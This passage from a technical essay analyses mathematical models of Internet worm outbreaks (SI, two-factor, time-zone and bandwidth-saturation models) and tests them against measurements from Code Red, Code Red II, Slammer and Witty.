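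Netcraft's measurements do not clearly show how many IIS servers were still vulnerable when the worm returned. In the BBC's figures, the vulnerable share fell from about 35% to 15%, which would leave 43% as many vulnerable servers as in July. *Code Red: Blessing in Disguise?* (2001), in the trade magazine Redmond, gives 34% in July and 2% in August. A survey taken late in August would include all the patching done after the worm returned, and so could understate the share still vulnerable on 1 August.

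Time of day could have lowered K even without patching. The July growth that Moore and colleagues measured took place between 7:00 and 12:30 in New York, while much of August's exponential growth happened during the American night. The United States had 44% of July's infected addresses, and the number of active machines followed office hours. But for time of day to explain the whole difference between a K of 1.2 and 0.7, only 57% as many vulnerable machines could have been online as in July. Growth should also have accelerated when American offices opened. Bellovin's ratios show no such acceleration, although approaching saturation could have hidden part of it.

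The number of machines that restarted the worm affects only the timing. A curve with K = 0.7 and a midpoint at 15:00 gives about five infected machines at midnight, or about 40 with K = 0.56. If Maiffret's 2,000 machines had all been probing at full speed at midnight, the midpoint would have come soon after 06:00. Presumably owners had cleaned most of these machines, or the machines were probing far below full speed.

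Kevin Houle of CERT/CC reported laboratory evidence for slow starts in *Re: Code Red growth stats* (2001). Sleeping copies of the worm woke at varying times, hours after midnight UTC, because the worm did not check the clock during its long sleeps. A newly woken machine probed about 160 addresses an hour, compared with more than 50,000 for a machine infected during the spreading phase. Scanning could increase for a while as copies woke, even without new infections. This makes it harder to fit a model to scan counts, but it does not easily explain a low K, since every machine infected after midnight probed at full speed.

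Nobody at the time could explain the apparent second rise in the evening. At 02:06 UTC on 2 August claffy reported that the count seemed to be accelerating again after its apparent peak, though CAIDA's monitor was impaired. Bellovin doubted that there were enough home servers to cause this. claffy suggested that students were starting their computers, or that administrators had rebooted without patching and gone home, leaving the machines to be reinfected. Whatever the cause, an SI model cannot produce a second rise, because its growth never accelerates again once it has slowed.

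### Code Red II

Code Red II began to exploit the same flaw on 4 August. It chose three-eighths of its targets from the infected machine's own /16 network, half from its own /8 and the other eighth from the whole Internet. If d is the density of vulnerable machines across all addresses, and d₈ and d₁₆ are the densities in the two surrounding networks, a machine making s probes per hour initially finds

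s(d/8 + d₈/2 + 3d₁₆/8)

vulnerable machines per hour. With equal densities this reduces to sd, the same as for random probing, so the worm gains only where vulnerable machines cluster. Suppose one address in 12,000 is vulnerable overall and in the /8, but a particular /16 contains 100 vulnerable machines. An infected machine there finds victims 7.5 times as fast as a randomly probing one. Once those 100 are infected, three-eighths of its probes are wasted.

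A single K cannot describe this, because the rate differs between networks and falls at different times in each. Staniford and colleagues said that a model would need to include how unevenly vulnerable machines were distributed, and they did not attempt one. Roessler had just defended the SI model against a suggestion on incidents.org that a model of infection along the links of an uneven network applied to Code Red. He argued that Code Red could spread equally easily from any vulnerable server to any other. His argument was sound for the older worm, but he also expected probes from Code Red II to follow a logistic curve and the new worm to infect no machine that earlier worms had missed. Staniford and colleagues pointed out that once Code Red II got past a firewall, it could spread very quickly through an internal network that random probes from outside would not have reached.

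The new worm was also harder to measure. It sent only an eighth of its probes to random addresses, and the /8 telescope, which contained no vulnerable machines, received none of the others. Most infected machines ran 300 threads, so each probed random addresses at a rate equivalent to about 38 threads, against 99 for Code Red. An observer close in address space to a cluster of infected machines would have seen heavy probing. Moore and colleagues saw no change in the overall probe rate after 4 August, and they could not tell the two worms apart without recording the contents of the packets.

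Roessler (2001), in *Re: Code Red, Virus Growth, and some misunderstandings*, examined separate counts of the two worms from a Dutch site the next day. Code Red had followed a logistic curve for its first hours and then declined slowly, probably because of patching. On 4 August the decline followed an upside-down logistic curve for about 18 hours, as he expected if the new worm was taking over the same servers, and then abruptly became exponential. He thought this was probably because the new worm rebooted each machine a day after infecting it, which also wiped the older worm from memory. An equation for this would need the number of machines Code Red II had infected 24 hours earlier, whereas the SI model uses only the number infected now.

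## The two-factor model of 2002: adding human response and congestion

In the SI model the number of infected machines never falls, so the number of probes reaching a network telescope should rise and then level off. On 19 July the number of probes fell for several hours before the worm stopped. Goldsmith (2001) posted hourly counts from Intelsat's /16 network the next day in *Possible CodeRed Connection Attempts*, and Eichmann replied with the complete set from Ohio.

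| Hour beginning (UTC) | Probes, Intelsat | Source addresses, Intelsat | Probes per source, Intelsat | Probes, Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | 556,220 | 117,946 | 4.7 | 520,973 |
| 19:00 | 547,087 | 115,193 | 4.7 | 513,513 |
| 20:00 | 540,009 | 115,983 | 4.7 | 513,894 |
| 21:00 | 519,810 | 111,290 | 4.7 | 499,642 |
| 22:00 | 499,565 | 107,106 | 4.7 | 480,850 |
| 23:00 | 390,019 | 89,331 | 4.4 | 449,712 |
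| 00:00 | 14,541 | 3,493 | 4.2 | 26,687 |

Both sets of counts collapse at 20:00 in their recorded times. The worm stopped at midnight UTC, so both sets used US Eastern daylight time. This settles the earlier doubt about the Ohio hours.

Between the peak hour and the hour beginning at 22:00, probes fell by 10% at Intelsat and 8% in Ohio. In the last hour they fell by a further 22% at Intelsat but only 6% in Ohio. Staniford's data for his overnight fit ended with the hour beginning at 20:00, when the Ohio count was about 1% below its peak, so he could not have seen much of this decline.

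Zou and colleagues proposed two causes for the decline and combined them in what they called the two-factor model. Owners were cleaning, patching and disconnecting machines and filtering traffic while the worm spread, and the worm's own traffic was congesting routers, which slowed its search for targets.

### The equations

The model sorts the N vulnerable machines into four groups: S are susceptible, I are infected and still probing, R were infected and have since left circulation, and Q left circulation before the worm reached them. J = I + R is the number of machines ever infected, which is what a running total of addresses measures. The equations are

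dS/dt = −β(t)SI − dQ/dt

dI/dt = β(t)SI − dR/dt

dR/dt = γI

dQ/dt = μSJ

β(t) = β0(1 − I/N)^η.

The term β(t)SI is the rate of new infections. β is the infection rate per pair of machines, so at the start of the outbreak β0N is the same quantity as K. Infected machines are removed at the rate γI, as in the SIR model.

The term for the removal of susceptible machines, μSJ, is new. Zou and colleagues reasoned that few owners patch at first because few have heard of the worm, that patching speeds up as news of infections spreads, and that it slows when few unpatched machines remain. Epidemics follow the same pattern, so they used the epidemic equation for patching, with J as the source of the news.

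The last equation represents congestion. β is close to β0 when few machines are infected and falls as I grows. The exponent η determines how sharply it falls, and η = 0 gives a constant rate. If η, γ and μ are all zero, the system reduces to the SI model.

The congestion term is the hardest part of the model to defend as a description of the Internet. It depends on the share of vulnerable machines that are infected, but routers fail because of the amount of traffic. With the same η, a worm that had infected 39% of 10,000 machines would slow down as much as one that had infected 39% of a million. A value of η fitted to Code Red is therefore of little use for forecasting the next worm.

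Zou and colleagues cite some direct evidence of trouble with routers, though none of it gives a value for η. According to notices from Cisco, the router manufacturer, probes to random addresses filled the address tables of some edge routers, exhausted their memory and made them restart. Zou and colleagues also cite a claim that the worm destabilised routing between networks, and a later study that disputes it.

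### The published curve

Zou and colleagues solved the equations numerically with N = 1,000,000, one machine infected at the start, η = 3, γ = 0.05, μ = 0.06/N and β0 = 0.8/N. They did not state the unit of time. If β0N = 0.8 corresponds to Staniford's K of 1.8 per hour, one unit is about 27 minutes, and an infected machine stays infectious for nine hours on average.

Recomputing the solution from these values gives the following shares of N. The last column shows the SI model with the same initial rate.

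| t | Infected and probing (I) | Infected, then removed (R) | Removed before infection (Q) | Ever infected (J) | SI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6% | under 1% | under 1% | 6% | 14% |
| 20 | 29% | 5% | 5% | 34% | 90% |
| 25 | 39% | 14% | 11% | 52% | almost 100% |
| 29 | 39% | 21% | 15% | 60% | almost 100% |
| 40 | 31% | 41% | 21% | 72% | almost 100% |

At first the number of infected machines grows by a factor of e^0.75, or about 2.1, per time unit, since the net rate is 0.8 − 0.05. Congestion then takes effect very early, so new infections per time unit peak at about t = 18, when the worm has reached only a fifth of the machines. In the SI model, they always peak when the worm has reached half of them.

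The number of infected machines peaks when β(t)S = γ, because new infections then only replace the infected machines that owners remove. Zou and colleagues put this peak at t = 29. With 39% of machines infected, β has fallen to (0.61)^3, or 23%, of its initial value. The number infected stays within about 2% of its maximum from t = 25 to t = 31. It then declines slowly, because congestion eases as owners remove infected machines, and each remaining one infects others more easily.

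To compare the two-factor model with the outbreak, Zou and colleagues averaged the hourly counts of source addresses from the two sites and plotted them with I(t) from noon to midnight UTC. They judged the match quite good. The model reproduces the rise, the rounded top and the fall, while the SI model cannot produce a fall. However, some of the late fall in the averaged data comes from a steep drop at Intelsat in the last hour that did not occur at Ohio.

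### Four simulated outbreaks

Zou and colleagues also simulated a million machines individually. At first, each infected machine attacked another every 10 time steps. To represent congestion, they lengthened this delay in proportion to the square of the share of machines ever infected, so that it averaged about 47 steps once half the machines had been infected. To represent human response, they immunised randomly chosen machines, infected or not, keeping the number immunised at half the number ever infected.

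They ran four scenarios 100 times each: neither factor, congestion alone, immunisation alone, and both together. They then compared the average curves with the graph of infected addresses published by Moore and Shannon. They wrote that the scenario with both factors matched the graph better than the one with neither, because its growth slowed when about half the population had been infected. They gave no numerical measure of the match for any scenario.

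The 100 runs with both factors never differed by more than 0.227% of the population, and Zou and colleagues concluded that a worm's spread is almost deterministic. Much of that regularity came from how they built the simulation, since early on every machine attacked at the same interval. *Monitoring and Early Warning for Internet Worms* (Zou, Gao and colleagues, 2003) simulated Code Red with machines that scanned random addresses at different speeds. Across 100 runs, the worm took from 200 to 258 minutes to reach 2% of its targets. A forecast of when it would reach that level could therefore miss by most of an hour, even with the correct parameters.

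### A fit with more parameters

Zou and colleagues reported that they chose γ, μ, β0 and η to make the model's solution match the observed data, and wrote that predicting future worms would require an analytical way to determine such parameters beforehand. The model was therefore fitted after the outbreak. It would be expected to fit better than the SI model because it has more adjustable parameters and the modeler can also choose the formulas for Q and β.

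Code Red's return in August was a chance to test the model with γ, μ and η fixed at their July values. The 2002 paper does not apply the model to the August data. It cites the milder return as evidence that patching works, and it says that no worm model can predict such a restart without analysis of the code.

The paper also makes the stronger claim that anyone who forecasts with the traditional model will "always overestimate" a worm's spread and damage. This is correct if the forecaster already knows N and the initial rate, because removal and congestion can only lower the curve. But a real forecaster has to estimate both, so an SI forecast can also be much too low. The logistic curve drawn through Eichmann's first hours of growth would have put the ceiling at less than half its eventual level.

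### Had the worm infected 60% or nearly all?

Zou and colleagues rejected the conclusion of Staniford and colleagues that the worm had nearly reached saturation. They argued that by 19:00 UTC it had infected only about 60% of the susceptible servers that were online.

The paper's figure of 60% is the value of J/N at the model's peak, not a count of servers. The published values of β0 and μ both have N in the denominator, so N cancels when the equations are rewritten in shares of the population. The curve therefore reaches 60% whether N is 500,000 or a million, with only a small change in timing. The curve's height in machines doesn't help determine N either. With N at a million, 60% means 600,000 infected machines, but the telescopes had recorded about 359,000 addresses by midnight. The plotted curve matches the hourly counts only after rescaling.

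Expressing the 359,000 infected addresses as a percentage of the vulnerable population therefore requires a separate estimate of that population, N. In their 2003 simulations of Code Red, Zou and colleagues, working with Gao, set N at 360,000 because that was roughly the number seen infected. A year earlier, they had rejected the assumption that the two numbers were equal. This was hardly a retraction, since they were studying only the first few percent of the outbreak, for which a rough N may be good enough.

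The formula N = K × 2^32/s gives a less circular estimate of the number of vulnerable machines, but the result depends heavily on s, the number of addresses each infected machine tried per second. With K = 1.8 per hour, the rate of 3.7 implied by repeated packets gives 586,000 vulnerable machines, so the 359,000 infected were 61% of the total. The timeout calculation's rate of 4.7 gives 79%, and the 5.8 from Maiffret's test gives 97%. The 61% agrees very well with Zou and colleagues, but the range is too wide to confirm or rule out their estimate.

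The hourly counts are a better test, because they measure how often the worm reached any given address. Each source that Goldsmith counted had tried at least one of the 65,536 addresses in his network. There were 117,946 sources in the peak hour, so an average address received at least 1.8 attempts. From 13:00 to 19:00 UTC, the total was at least 5.4 attempts per address. If the attempts were random, the chance that a vulnerable server received none, despite being online and reachable throughout, was at most e^−5.4, or about one in 200. Eichmann's counts, with the background subtracted, give about one in 110.

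For 40% of such servers to remain uninfected at 19:00, roughly five out of every six attempts on a vulnerable server would have had to fail. The two-factor curve implies a much weaker attack. At its peak, the infection rate for a susceptible machine, β(t)I, is 0.07 per time unit, or about 0.16 per hour if a unit is 27 minutes.

This is strong evidence for near-saturation among servers that were reachable all day. It does not apply to servers that were behind filters or switched off. Some of these may have been vulnerable, and a census that included them would give a lower percentage, but Zou and colleagues did not include them among susceptible servers online.

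### Is there evidence for the two factors?

Congestion should have reduced the number of probes arriving from each infected machine, whether the machines sent fewer or routers lost some on the way. The table of Intelsat's counts shows 4.7 probes per source at the peak, slightly more than the 4.4 to 4.5 during the steepest growth. This ratio cannot rule out local failures, because a source that a broken router cut off completely would be missing from both the probe and source counts. But it shows no sign of the general slowdown to 23% that the fitted curve requires.

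Comparing probe counts with I(t) also ignores the effect of congestion on those counts. If β falls because fewer probes get through, the number that arrive is proportional to β(t)I, so a count would follow I only if congestion did not affect it. With the published values, β(t)I is about 15% higher at t = 40 than at the peak, because easing congestion more than offsets the removal of machines. Taken literally, the model predicts a rise in probes in the last hours of 19 July, when they were falling. Congestion mattered far more for Slammer in January 2003.

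The evidence for removal is mixed. Zou and colleagues read from Moore and Shannon's graph that more than 150,000 of some 350,000 infected machines had gone silent before midnight. Moore and Shannon wrote in the accompanying text that "many" infected machines had been patched, rebooted or filtered during the day, but the later paper by Moore and colleagues says "a few". Both texts state that most of the machines fell silent only in the last hour before midnight and attribute the large rise in silent machines to the worm's programmed stop.

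Some of the earlier silence was probably a measurement error. Moore and colleagues counted a machine as silent from the last probe they saw, and by the evening they had lost the full /8 record. An infected machine hit the two /16 networks about 1.2 times an hour, so on those networks alone, 30% of the machines that probed right up to midnight would seem to have stopped more than an hour earlier. The /8 sample would have reduced this error by an unknown amount. Machines with fast clocks would also have stopped early, because the worm took the date from each machine's own clock.

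The change of instruments probably also contributed to the early bend in Moore and Shannon's graph, the feature the four simulations were meant to explain.

Patching cannot account for most of the removals in the fitted curve. If midnight corresponds to t = 40, the curve implies that owners had by then permanently removed 57% of all the machines ever infected. Moore and colleagues' survey suggests that repairs were far slower. Working back from the end of July with their figures gives a patched share of roughly a fifth on 24 July, five days after the outbreak. Most of the decline on the 19th must have come from something quicker and easier to reverse, such as filters, reboots or people going home.

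### Switching off for the night

Moore and colleagues suspected that the daily rhythm of infections in August came from office computers whose users did not know they were running a web server and switched them off when they went home. The decline on 19 July, a Thursday, began between 2 and 3 p.m. US Eastern time and continued until 8 p.m. The United States had 44% of the infected addresses, so switching off about one in five infected machines there would alone have reduced probes worldwide by 9%. Machines starting up in East Asia, where it was morning by then, would have offset part of this.

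Dagon, Zou and Lee (2006), in *Modeling Botnet Propagation Using Time Zones*, wrote down equations for this effect. They defined α(t) as the share of vulnerable machines that are online at time t, a function that repeats every 24 hours. For a single time zone,

dI/dt = βα²(t)I(N − I − R) − γα(t)I.

The factor α is squared in the first term because an infection requires both the attacking machine and its target to be online. It appears once in the second term because owners generally clean or disconnect machines only while the machines are running. An outside observer sees α(t)I infected machines, the ones that are online. If the model has several zones, each has its own α, and machines in any zone can infect machines in any other. If α is always 1, the model reduces to the SIR model.

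They collected data by redirecting the control traffic of about 50 botnets to sinkholes over six months. They chose one botnet with 350,000 members that had spread by random scanning, and divided its machines into North American, European and Asian groups. For each group they computed α by scaling each day's traffic to a maximum of one, averaging the days and smoothing the result. The time-zone model followed the daily waves in the European group much better than the SIR model, which has no mechanism for producing them. This is a weak test because they computed α from the same traffic that the model was reproducing.

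A second experiment was closer to a forecast. Dagon and colleagues took three botnets that exploited the same flaw within the same three weeks, fitted the model to the first and used it to predict the other two. The predicted rhythm matched in Europe, but the results were worse in North America, where one botnet grew slightly after two days instead of shrinking, and in Asia, where the first two days had a different pattern from the third. They had scaled all the curves to a common height, and they said that the model predicts a botnet's rhythm but not its size.

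Their paper uses Code Red only as the pattern for a hypothetical worm with 360,000 vulnerable machines, divided equally among the three regions, and no removal. They did not fit the model to the 19 July outbreak. The hypothetical worm infected the most machines in its first six hours when it was released at noon UTC. A worm released at midnight UTC spread faster at first than one released at 06:00, but had fallen behind after eight hours.

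The time-zone model's equations would need a change to apply to the real Code Red. In the model, an infected machine is still infected when its owner switches it back on, but switching a machine off removed Code Red. This difference doesn't affect the evening decline. The next morning, however, the machine would have started clean and, at 1.8 attempts per hour, would have been infected again after about half an hour on average.

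### Several mechanisms, one curve

The number of probes reaching a telescope is proportional to the number of infected machines, multiplied by the share of them online and the number of probes each one gets through. A 10% fall over four hours could come from a drop in any of the three, and the hourly total alone is not enough to identify which. The consequences for the next day are very different depending on the cause.

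| Cause | Size needed for a 10% fall | Expected next day if the worm had kept running |
|---|---|---|
| Owners clean or disconnect machines for good | 2.6% of infected machines per hour, with no new infections | Further decline |
| People switch machines off for the evening | 23% of those in the United States | Recovery in the morning |
| Routers lose probes | 10% of each machine's probes | Recovery once traffic eases |

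Chen and colleagues provide another example. They compared their model's running total of infected addresses with the same graph from Moore and Shannon. The model assumed 500,000 vulnerable machines, two scans per second, constant rates of cleaning and patching, and no congestion. Its curve has a similar S shape and levels off at a similar height. But these values give a K of only 0.84 per hour, so a worm starting from a single machine would need some 17 hours to reach half of its eventual total, while the real one took about six. Two graphs with different time axes can look alike even when the growth rates differ by a factor of two.

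If one model included all the mechanisms, many combinations of parameters would fit equally well, because a larger γ could compensate for a smaller evening effect. Separating the mechanisms takes a second kind of measurement. Probes per source are informative about congestion, repeated visits to the same servers about patching, and counts by country about computers being switched off. Moore and colleagues made counts by country for August and found morning rises that permanent removal cannot explain. Owners were also patching, but on a scale of hours the working day had more influence.

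The choice of mechanism matters most when someone extends the curve. After another 24 hours, the number of machines probing in the two-factor solution is less than a tenth of its peak. But in August, when the worm ran for 19 days without a programmed stop, it came back every working morning.

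## Slammer in January 2003: a forecast of speed borne out and a curve that broke

Code Red took about six hours to reach half of its eventual victims. In 2002 Staniford and colleagues argued that a worm built for speed could infect most or all vulnerable machines in a few minutes to an hour. The slides of a talk they gave are dated 1 April 2002, almost ten months before Slammer appeared, so this was a real forecast.

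They expected the speed to come from faster probing, a list of likely targets drawn up before release, and coordination that kept copies of the worm from repeatedly searching the same addresses. In their simulations of 300,000 vulnerable machines, raising the probe rate from 10 to 100 per second brought the infection time below an hour, and adding the list and the coordination cut it to about 15 minutes. The effect of faster probing alone follows from the SI model. At 100 random probes per second, K is 25 per hour, and the worm spreads from one machine to 99.99% of the population in 52 minutes.

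They forecast what a worm could do but not when someone would write one. A few years without such a worm would not have refuted the forecast, but a single fast worm could confirm it, and Slammer did so within a year.

### A worm that did not wait for replies

Slammer began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software and its smaller desktop version. Microsoft had already released a patch for the flaw. The worm's traffic cut off many sites, though it did not damage the machines it infected. Airlines cancelled flights, and some of Bank of America's cash machines failed, as did the data-entry terminals of the emergency call service in Bellevue, Washington.

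Slammer picked addresses at random, as Code Red had done, and used no prepared list or coordination between copies. Unlike Code Red, it did not have to wait for a reply or a timeout. Its 376 bytes of code fitted into a single 404-byte packet, which it sent using UDP, a protocol that requires no reply. An infected server could therefore send copies as fast as its network connection would carry them.

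A connection of 100 megabits per second can carry about 30,000 Slammer packets per second. The fastest machine reported in *Inside the Slammer Worm* sent 26,000 per second, and the early average of 4,000 per infected machine required roughly 13 megabits per second. Staniford and colleagues had pointed out that a worm could probe at a rate proportional to its bandwidth, but the fastest worm in their simulations sent only 100 probes per second. They were right about the overall speed, although Slammer reached it with only one of their three mechanisms, fast probing, at a much higher rate than they had simulated.

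### What the monitors recorded

*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, by Moore and colleagues, was a first analysis of the outbreak, based on data from several independent networks. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, who had made the forecast, were among its six authors.

| Quantity | Published value |
|---|---|
| Initial compromise rate (K) | 7 per minute, give or take 1 |
| Doubling time in the first minute | 8.5 seconds, give or take 1 |
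| Peak scan rate, after about three minutes | over 55 million probes per second |
| Share of vulnerable machines infected within ten minutes | over 90% |
| Distinct infected addresses seen in the first 30 minutes | 74,856 |

The first two rows are inconsistent under the SI model. If K is 7 per minute, the infected population doubles in 5.9 seconds. The published 8.5 seconds appears to be 1/K, the time the population takes to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The same mistake would explain the 37-minute doubling time for Code Red, since 1/K is 37.5 minutes when K is 1.6 per hour.

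The best record of the first minutes came from an unused network at the University of Wisconsin, which logged every packet it received. Its logging failed temporarily about 2 minutes and 40 seconds after the outbreak began, shortly before the reported peak. The height of the peak is more certain than its timing, because every network of known size gave the same total scan rate.

Moore, Paxson and colleagues inferred the 90% from how much of the Internet the worm had searched, because nobody had a census of vulnerable SQL servers. If the probes are random and the worm has tried 90% of all addresses, it should also have tried about 90% of the vulnerable ones. They estimated that searching that much of the Internet at the peak rate would take a little more than ten minutes. Savage, another of the six researchers, put it at under ten minutes in his lecture slides.

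Simple probability gives a much shorter time than ten minutes. At its peak rate of 55 million probes per second, the worm sends an average of one probe per Internet address every 78 seconds. After three minutes at that rate, each address has received an average of 2.3 probes, and the share not yet tried has fallen to e^−2.3, or 10%. Ten minutes is therefore best read as a cautious upper limit. Some caution was reasonable, because servers behind jammed or failed links would have received fewer probes than the monitors did.

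### Why 74,856 is only a lower bound

Researchers could list nearly all the addresses infected by Code Red by recording every source that probed one large network telescope. Faults in Slammer's random number generator made this impossible for Slammer.

The generator produced each number by multiplying the previous one by 214,013, adding a constant and keeping the last 32 bits. The worm's author used the wrong constant and also failed to clear a register, so leftover data changed the constant again. Because of these errors, two bits in the first byte of the target address never changed in a running copy of the worm. Each copy could therefore reach at most a quarter of all addresses, and fewer if the generator repeated a shorter cycle.

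Many copies therefore never probed a given telescope, however long they ran. A complete count would have needed monitors in every cycle, and the cycles differed between versions of a Windows software library. Moore, Paxson and colleagues concluded that the real number of infected machines was certainly higher than 74,856. Few machines would have changed address during the half-hour observation period, so the count avoided the overcounting that affected Code Red.

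The same faults had little effect on estimates of the total scan rate. Each copy started from the number of milliseconds since its machine had booted, which spread the copies over the cycles roughly at random. Suppose a cycle contains L addresses and each copy sends s probes per second. A copy lands in that cycle with probability L/2^32, and then probes each address in it s/L times per second. Multiplying the two gives an expected rate of s/2^32 probes per second at each address, regardless of the cycle's length. Averaged over many copies, all addresses therefore receive probes at the same rate, so even a fairly small telescope gives a good estimate of the total.

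### The fit, and where it failed

*Inside the Slammer Worm* compares the SI model with records from DShield, a project that pools intrusion reports from many networks. The fitted curve has K = 6.7 per minute, a midpoint at about nine seconds past 05:30 UTC, and a ceiling of 2,050 probes per two-second sample above a constant background of 28. On this curve, the worm's probes rise from about 9 per sample to about 1,000 in less than 50 seconds. The data match the curve very closely through most of that rise, which is strong evidence for exponential growth at a steady rate.

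The recorded probe rate then levels off abruptly, while the fitted curve keeps rising and would pass 1,500 probes per sample ten seconds after its midpoint. The published graph's scale ends at 1,100, so the curve's ceiling of 2,050 is an extrapolation beyond any rate recorded during the minute shown. Moore, Paxson and colleagues attributed the break to full network links and to networks that failed or shut down under the load.

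The fitted K can be checked against the worm's probe rate and the number of infected addresses. This is a calculation from the published figures, not a published result. With 4,000 probes per second and 75,000 vulnerable machines,

K = 4,000 × 75,000 / 2^32 ≈ 0.070 per second,

or 4.2 per minute, which gives a doubling time of 10 seconds. That looks close to the published 8.5 seconds, but the fair comparison is with the 6.2 seconds implied by a K of 6.7. The calculated rate is too low by a factor of 1.6.

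The difference between the fitted and calculated K could come from an undercount of victims or an underestimate of the average probe rate. At 4,000 probes per second, the fitted K of 6.7 requires about 120,000 vulnerable machines. Savage's slides give roughly 100,000 infected machines, which would raise the calculated K to 5.6. With only 75,000 machines, a rate of 6,400 probes per second would produce the fitted K.

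Even so, the formula accounts well for the difference between Slammer and Code Red. Each Slammer copy probed addresses about 850 times as fast as a Code Red copy, assuming 4.7 probes per second for Code Red, but only about a fifth as many machines were vulnerable. The formula therefore gives Slammer a K about 180 times as large as Code Red's, while the fitted values differ by a factor of 220 to 250. Someone who knew the probe rate and the approximate number of vulnerable servers in advance could have forecast Slammer's early growth to within a factor of two.

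### What happens when the links are full

If all 75,000 machines had each kept sending 4,000 probes per second, the total would have reached 300 million per second, but the measured peak was less than a fifth of that. Paxson explained the difference in a message to a network operators' mailing list, *Re: looking for Slammer infectee access link speeds* (2004). One infected machine could often fill the link between its site and the Internet, so further infections behind that link added nothing to the worm's overall scan rate. According to Savage, the worm grew like an ordinary random-scanning worm for about a minute before it started to fill these links.

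This changes the equation for the infected share a. In the SI model, twice as many infected machines send twice as many probes. Once the total is stuck at S probes per second, every uninfected machine faces the same risk however many others carry the worm, and the equation becomes

da/dt = (S/2^32)(1 − a).

The factor a no longer appears on the right-hand side, so the infection rate no longer rises with the number of infected machines. With S at 55 million per second, the uninfected share halves every 54 seconds. The curve starts to flatten as soon as the links fill, whereas an SI curve keeps steepening until half the machines are infected.

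It also changes what a flat scan rate means. Staniford and colleagues had taken Code Red's plateau as a sign that the worm had infected nearly all vulnerable servers, but Slammer's scan rate could flatten while most were still uninfected, because the network links could carry no more traffic. A forecaster who took the plateau as the end of the outbreak would have badly underestimated how many infections were still to come.

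The congestion term in the two-factor model does not include link capacities, so it does not describe this effect. Staniford and colleagues wrote in 2002 that copies of a fast worm might interfere with each other through congestion, and called the effect difficult to analyse.

### Models for limited bandwidth

Kesidis, Hamadeh and Jiwasurat (2005), in *Coupled Kermack-McKendrick models for randomly scanning and bandwidth-saturating internet worms*, adapted the standard epidemic equations of Kermack and McKendrick to this situation. The simplest version of their model divides the Internet into M local networks, such as those of companies, each with C vulnerable servers and one link to the rest of the Internet. One infected server fills the link, so the network sends σ probes per second whether one or all of its servers are infected. The model ignores infections between servers in the same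 network and assumes the core of the Internet never becomes congested.

Let yᵢ be the number of networks with exactly i infected servers, and Y the number with at least one. The worm's total scan rate is then σY. A network with i infected servers has C − i left to infect, which gives

βᵢ = σ(C − i)/2^32

dy₀/dt = −β₀y₀Y

dyᵢ/dt = (βᵢ₋₁yᵢ₋₁ − βᵢyᵢ)Y for i from 1 to C.

The first term in the last equation counts networks that gain their i-th infection, and the second counts those that move on to the next. Adding the equations for all infected networks gives

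dY/dt = β₀(M − Y)Y,

which is the SI equation with networks in place of machines. In this version the total scan rate still follows a logistic curve, but the curve levels off when every network has at least one infected server, long before every server is infected.

Kesidis (2005), in *PSU worm modeling and emulation project*, gives the values chosen for Slammer: an initial rate of 15,000 probes per second for each infected server, an 18-fold fall in that rate by the end, and 73,784 infected servers in total. The fall implies that 18 servers end up sharing one link (C = 18), and dividing the total by 18 gives 4,099 networks.

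The calculation below shows how far the scan rate and the infection diverge. If *a* is the share of all servers that are infected, and infections fall at random, a network has no infected servers with probability (1 − *a*)^18. Kesidis's values give the following figures.

| Servers infected | Scan rate as a share of its maximum | Probes per second per infected server |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 13,800 |
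| 5% | 60% | 10,000 |
| 10% | 85% | 7,100 |
| 25% | 99% | 3,300 |
| 50% | 100% | 1,700 |
| 100% | 100% | 830 |

By the time 10% of the servers are infected, a telescope already records 85% of the maximum scan rate. The worm infects the next 80% in only about two and a half minutes, but the telescope's counts barely change during that time.

The simple version fits Slammer less well than its close match to three chosen numbers might suggest. Li, Jiwasurat and colleagues report in *Emulation of “single-packet” UDP Scanning Worms in Large Enterprises* that it overestimated the worm's total scan rate. This may be because its parameters make the worm spread too fast. With a starting rate of 15,000 probes per second per machine and 73,784 servers, the initial growth rate is 15.5 per minute, more than twice the measured K of 6.7, and the total scan rate reaches half its maximum about 32 seconds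 after the first infection. That starting rate is also nearly four times the average of 4,000 in *Inside the Slammer Worm*. Measurements of the rate per machine were noisy, and Kesidis attributes most of their oscillation to errors magnified by scaling up from a small network telescope.

Other values would also match the growth rate and the peak. With 73,784 servers, a K of 6.7 and a peak of 55 million probes per second, the same equations give 8,500 networks, each with roughly nine servers and sending about 6,500 probes per second. C is therefore a value that makes the model fit, and the fit is poor evidence of how many servers a typical network contained.

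A more general version did reproduce the measured scan rate, according to Li, Jiwasurat and colleagues. It allows groups of networks to have different numbers of vulnerable servers, and Kesidis used routing data for Slammer to define the groups. *A model of the spread of randomly scanning Internet worms that saturate access links* (2008) also reports an accurate match to Slammer's total scan rate, while keeping the assumption that one infected server fills a link immediately. Both results explain the outbreak using data from the outbreak itself. They show that full links and uneven networks are enough to produce the curve, but a forecaster on 24 January 2003 did not have the data used to set the parameters.

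Weaver, Hamadeh and colleagues (2004), in *Preliminary results using scale-down to explore worm dynamics*, simulated a smaller Internet and calibrated the simulation by trying to reproduce Slammer's recorded behaviour. Kesidis found that his coupled equations gave results similar to their simulation with equal clusters of servers. Weaver and colleagues also used routing data to give the clusters unequal sizes, and Kesidis later added this refinement to his equations.

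If two networks start with one infected machine each and have the same growth rate K, a network a tenth of the size reaches its midpoint ln(10)/K sooner. For Slammer, that is about 20 seconds off the 100 seconds the SI model needs to infect half of 75,000 machines. Chance also matters more in the smaller network, because each early infection represents ten in the full one. A scaled-down simulation is therefore a more reliable guide to the shape of the curve than to its timing.

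In October 2003, nine months after the outbreak, Wagner, Dübendorfer and colleagues described a simulator for worms limited by bandwidth in *Experiences with worm propagation simulations*. All such models require the speeds of the infected machines' links, which were hard to find out afterwards. Paxson was still looking for the link speeds of Slammer's victims in May 2004.

### Carrying the lessons to the Witty worm

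Slammer also led Moore, Paxson and colleagues to forecast that an equally fast worm could infect 20,000 machines in under an hour. Attackers had previously had little reason to write scanning worms for software on fewer machines than about that number, because a random probe so rarely finds one. In the SI model, a worm with 4,000 probes per second goes from one machine to 90% of 20,000 in about 11 minutes.

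The Witty worm of March 2004 showed that small populations had become vulnerable to fast worms, as forecast. It attacked a flaw in several security products and infected about 12,000 machines, reaching its peak after 67 minutes. The forecast time was also of the right order of magnitude for a worm whose copies sent fewer probes than Slammer's.

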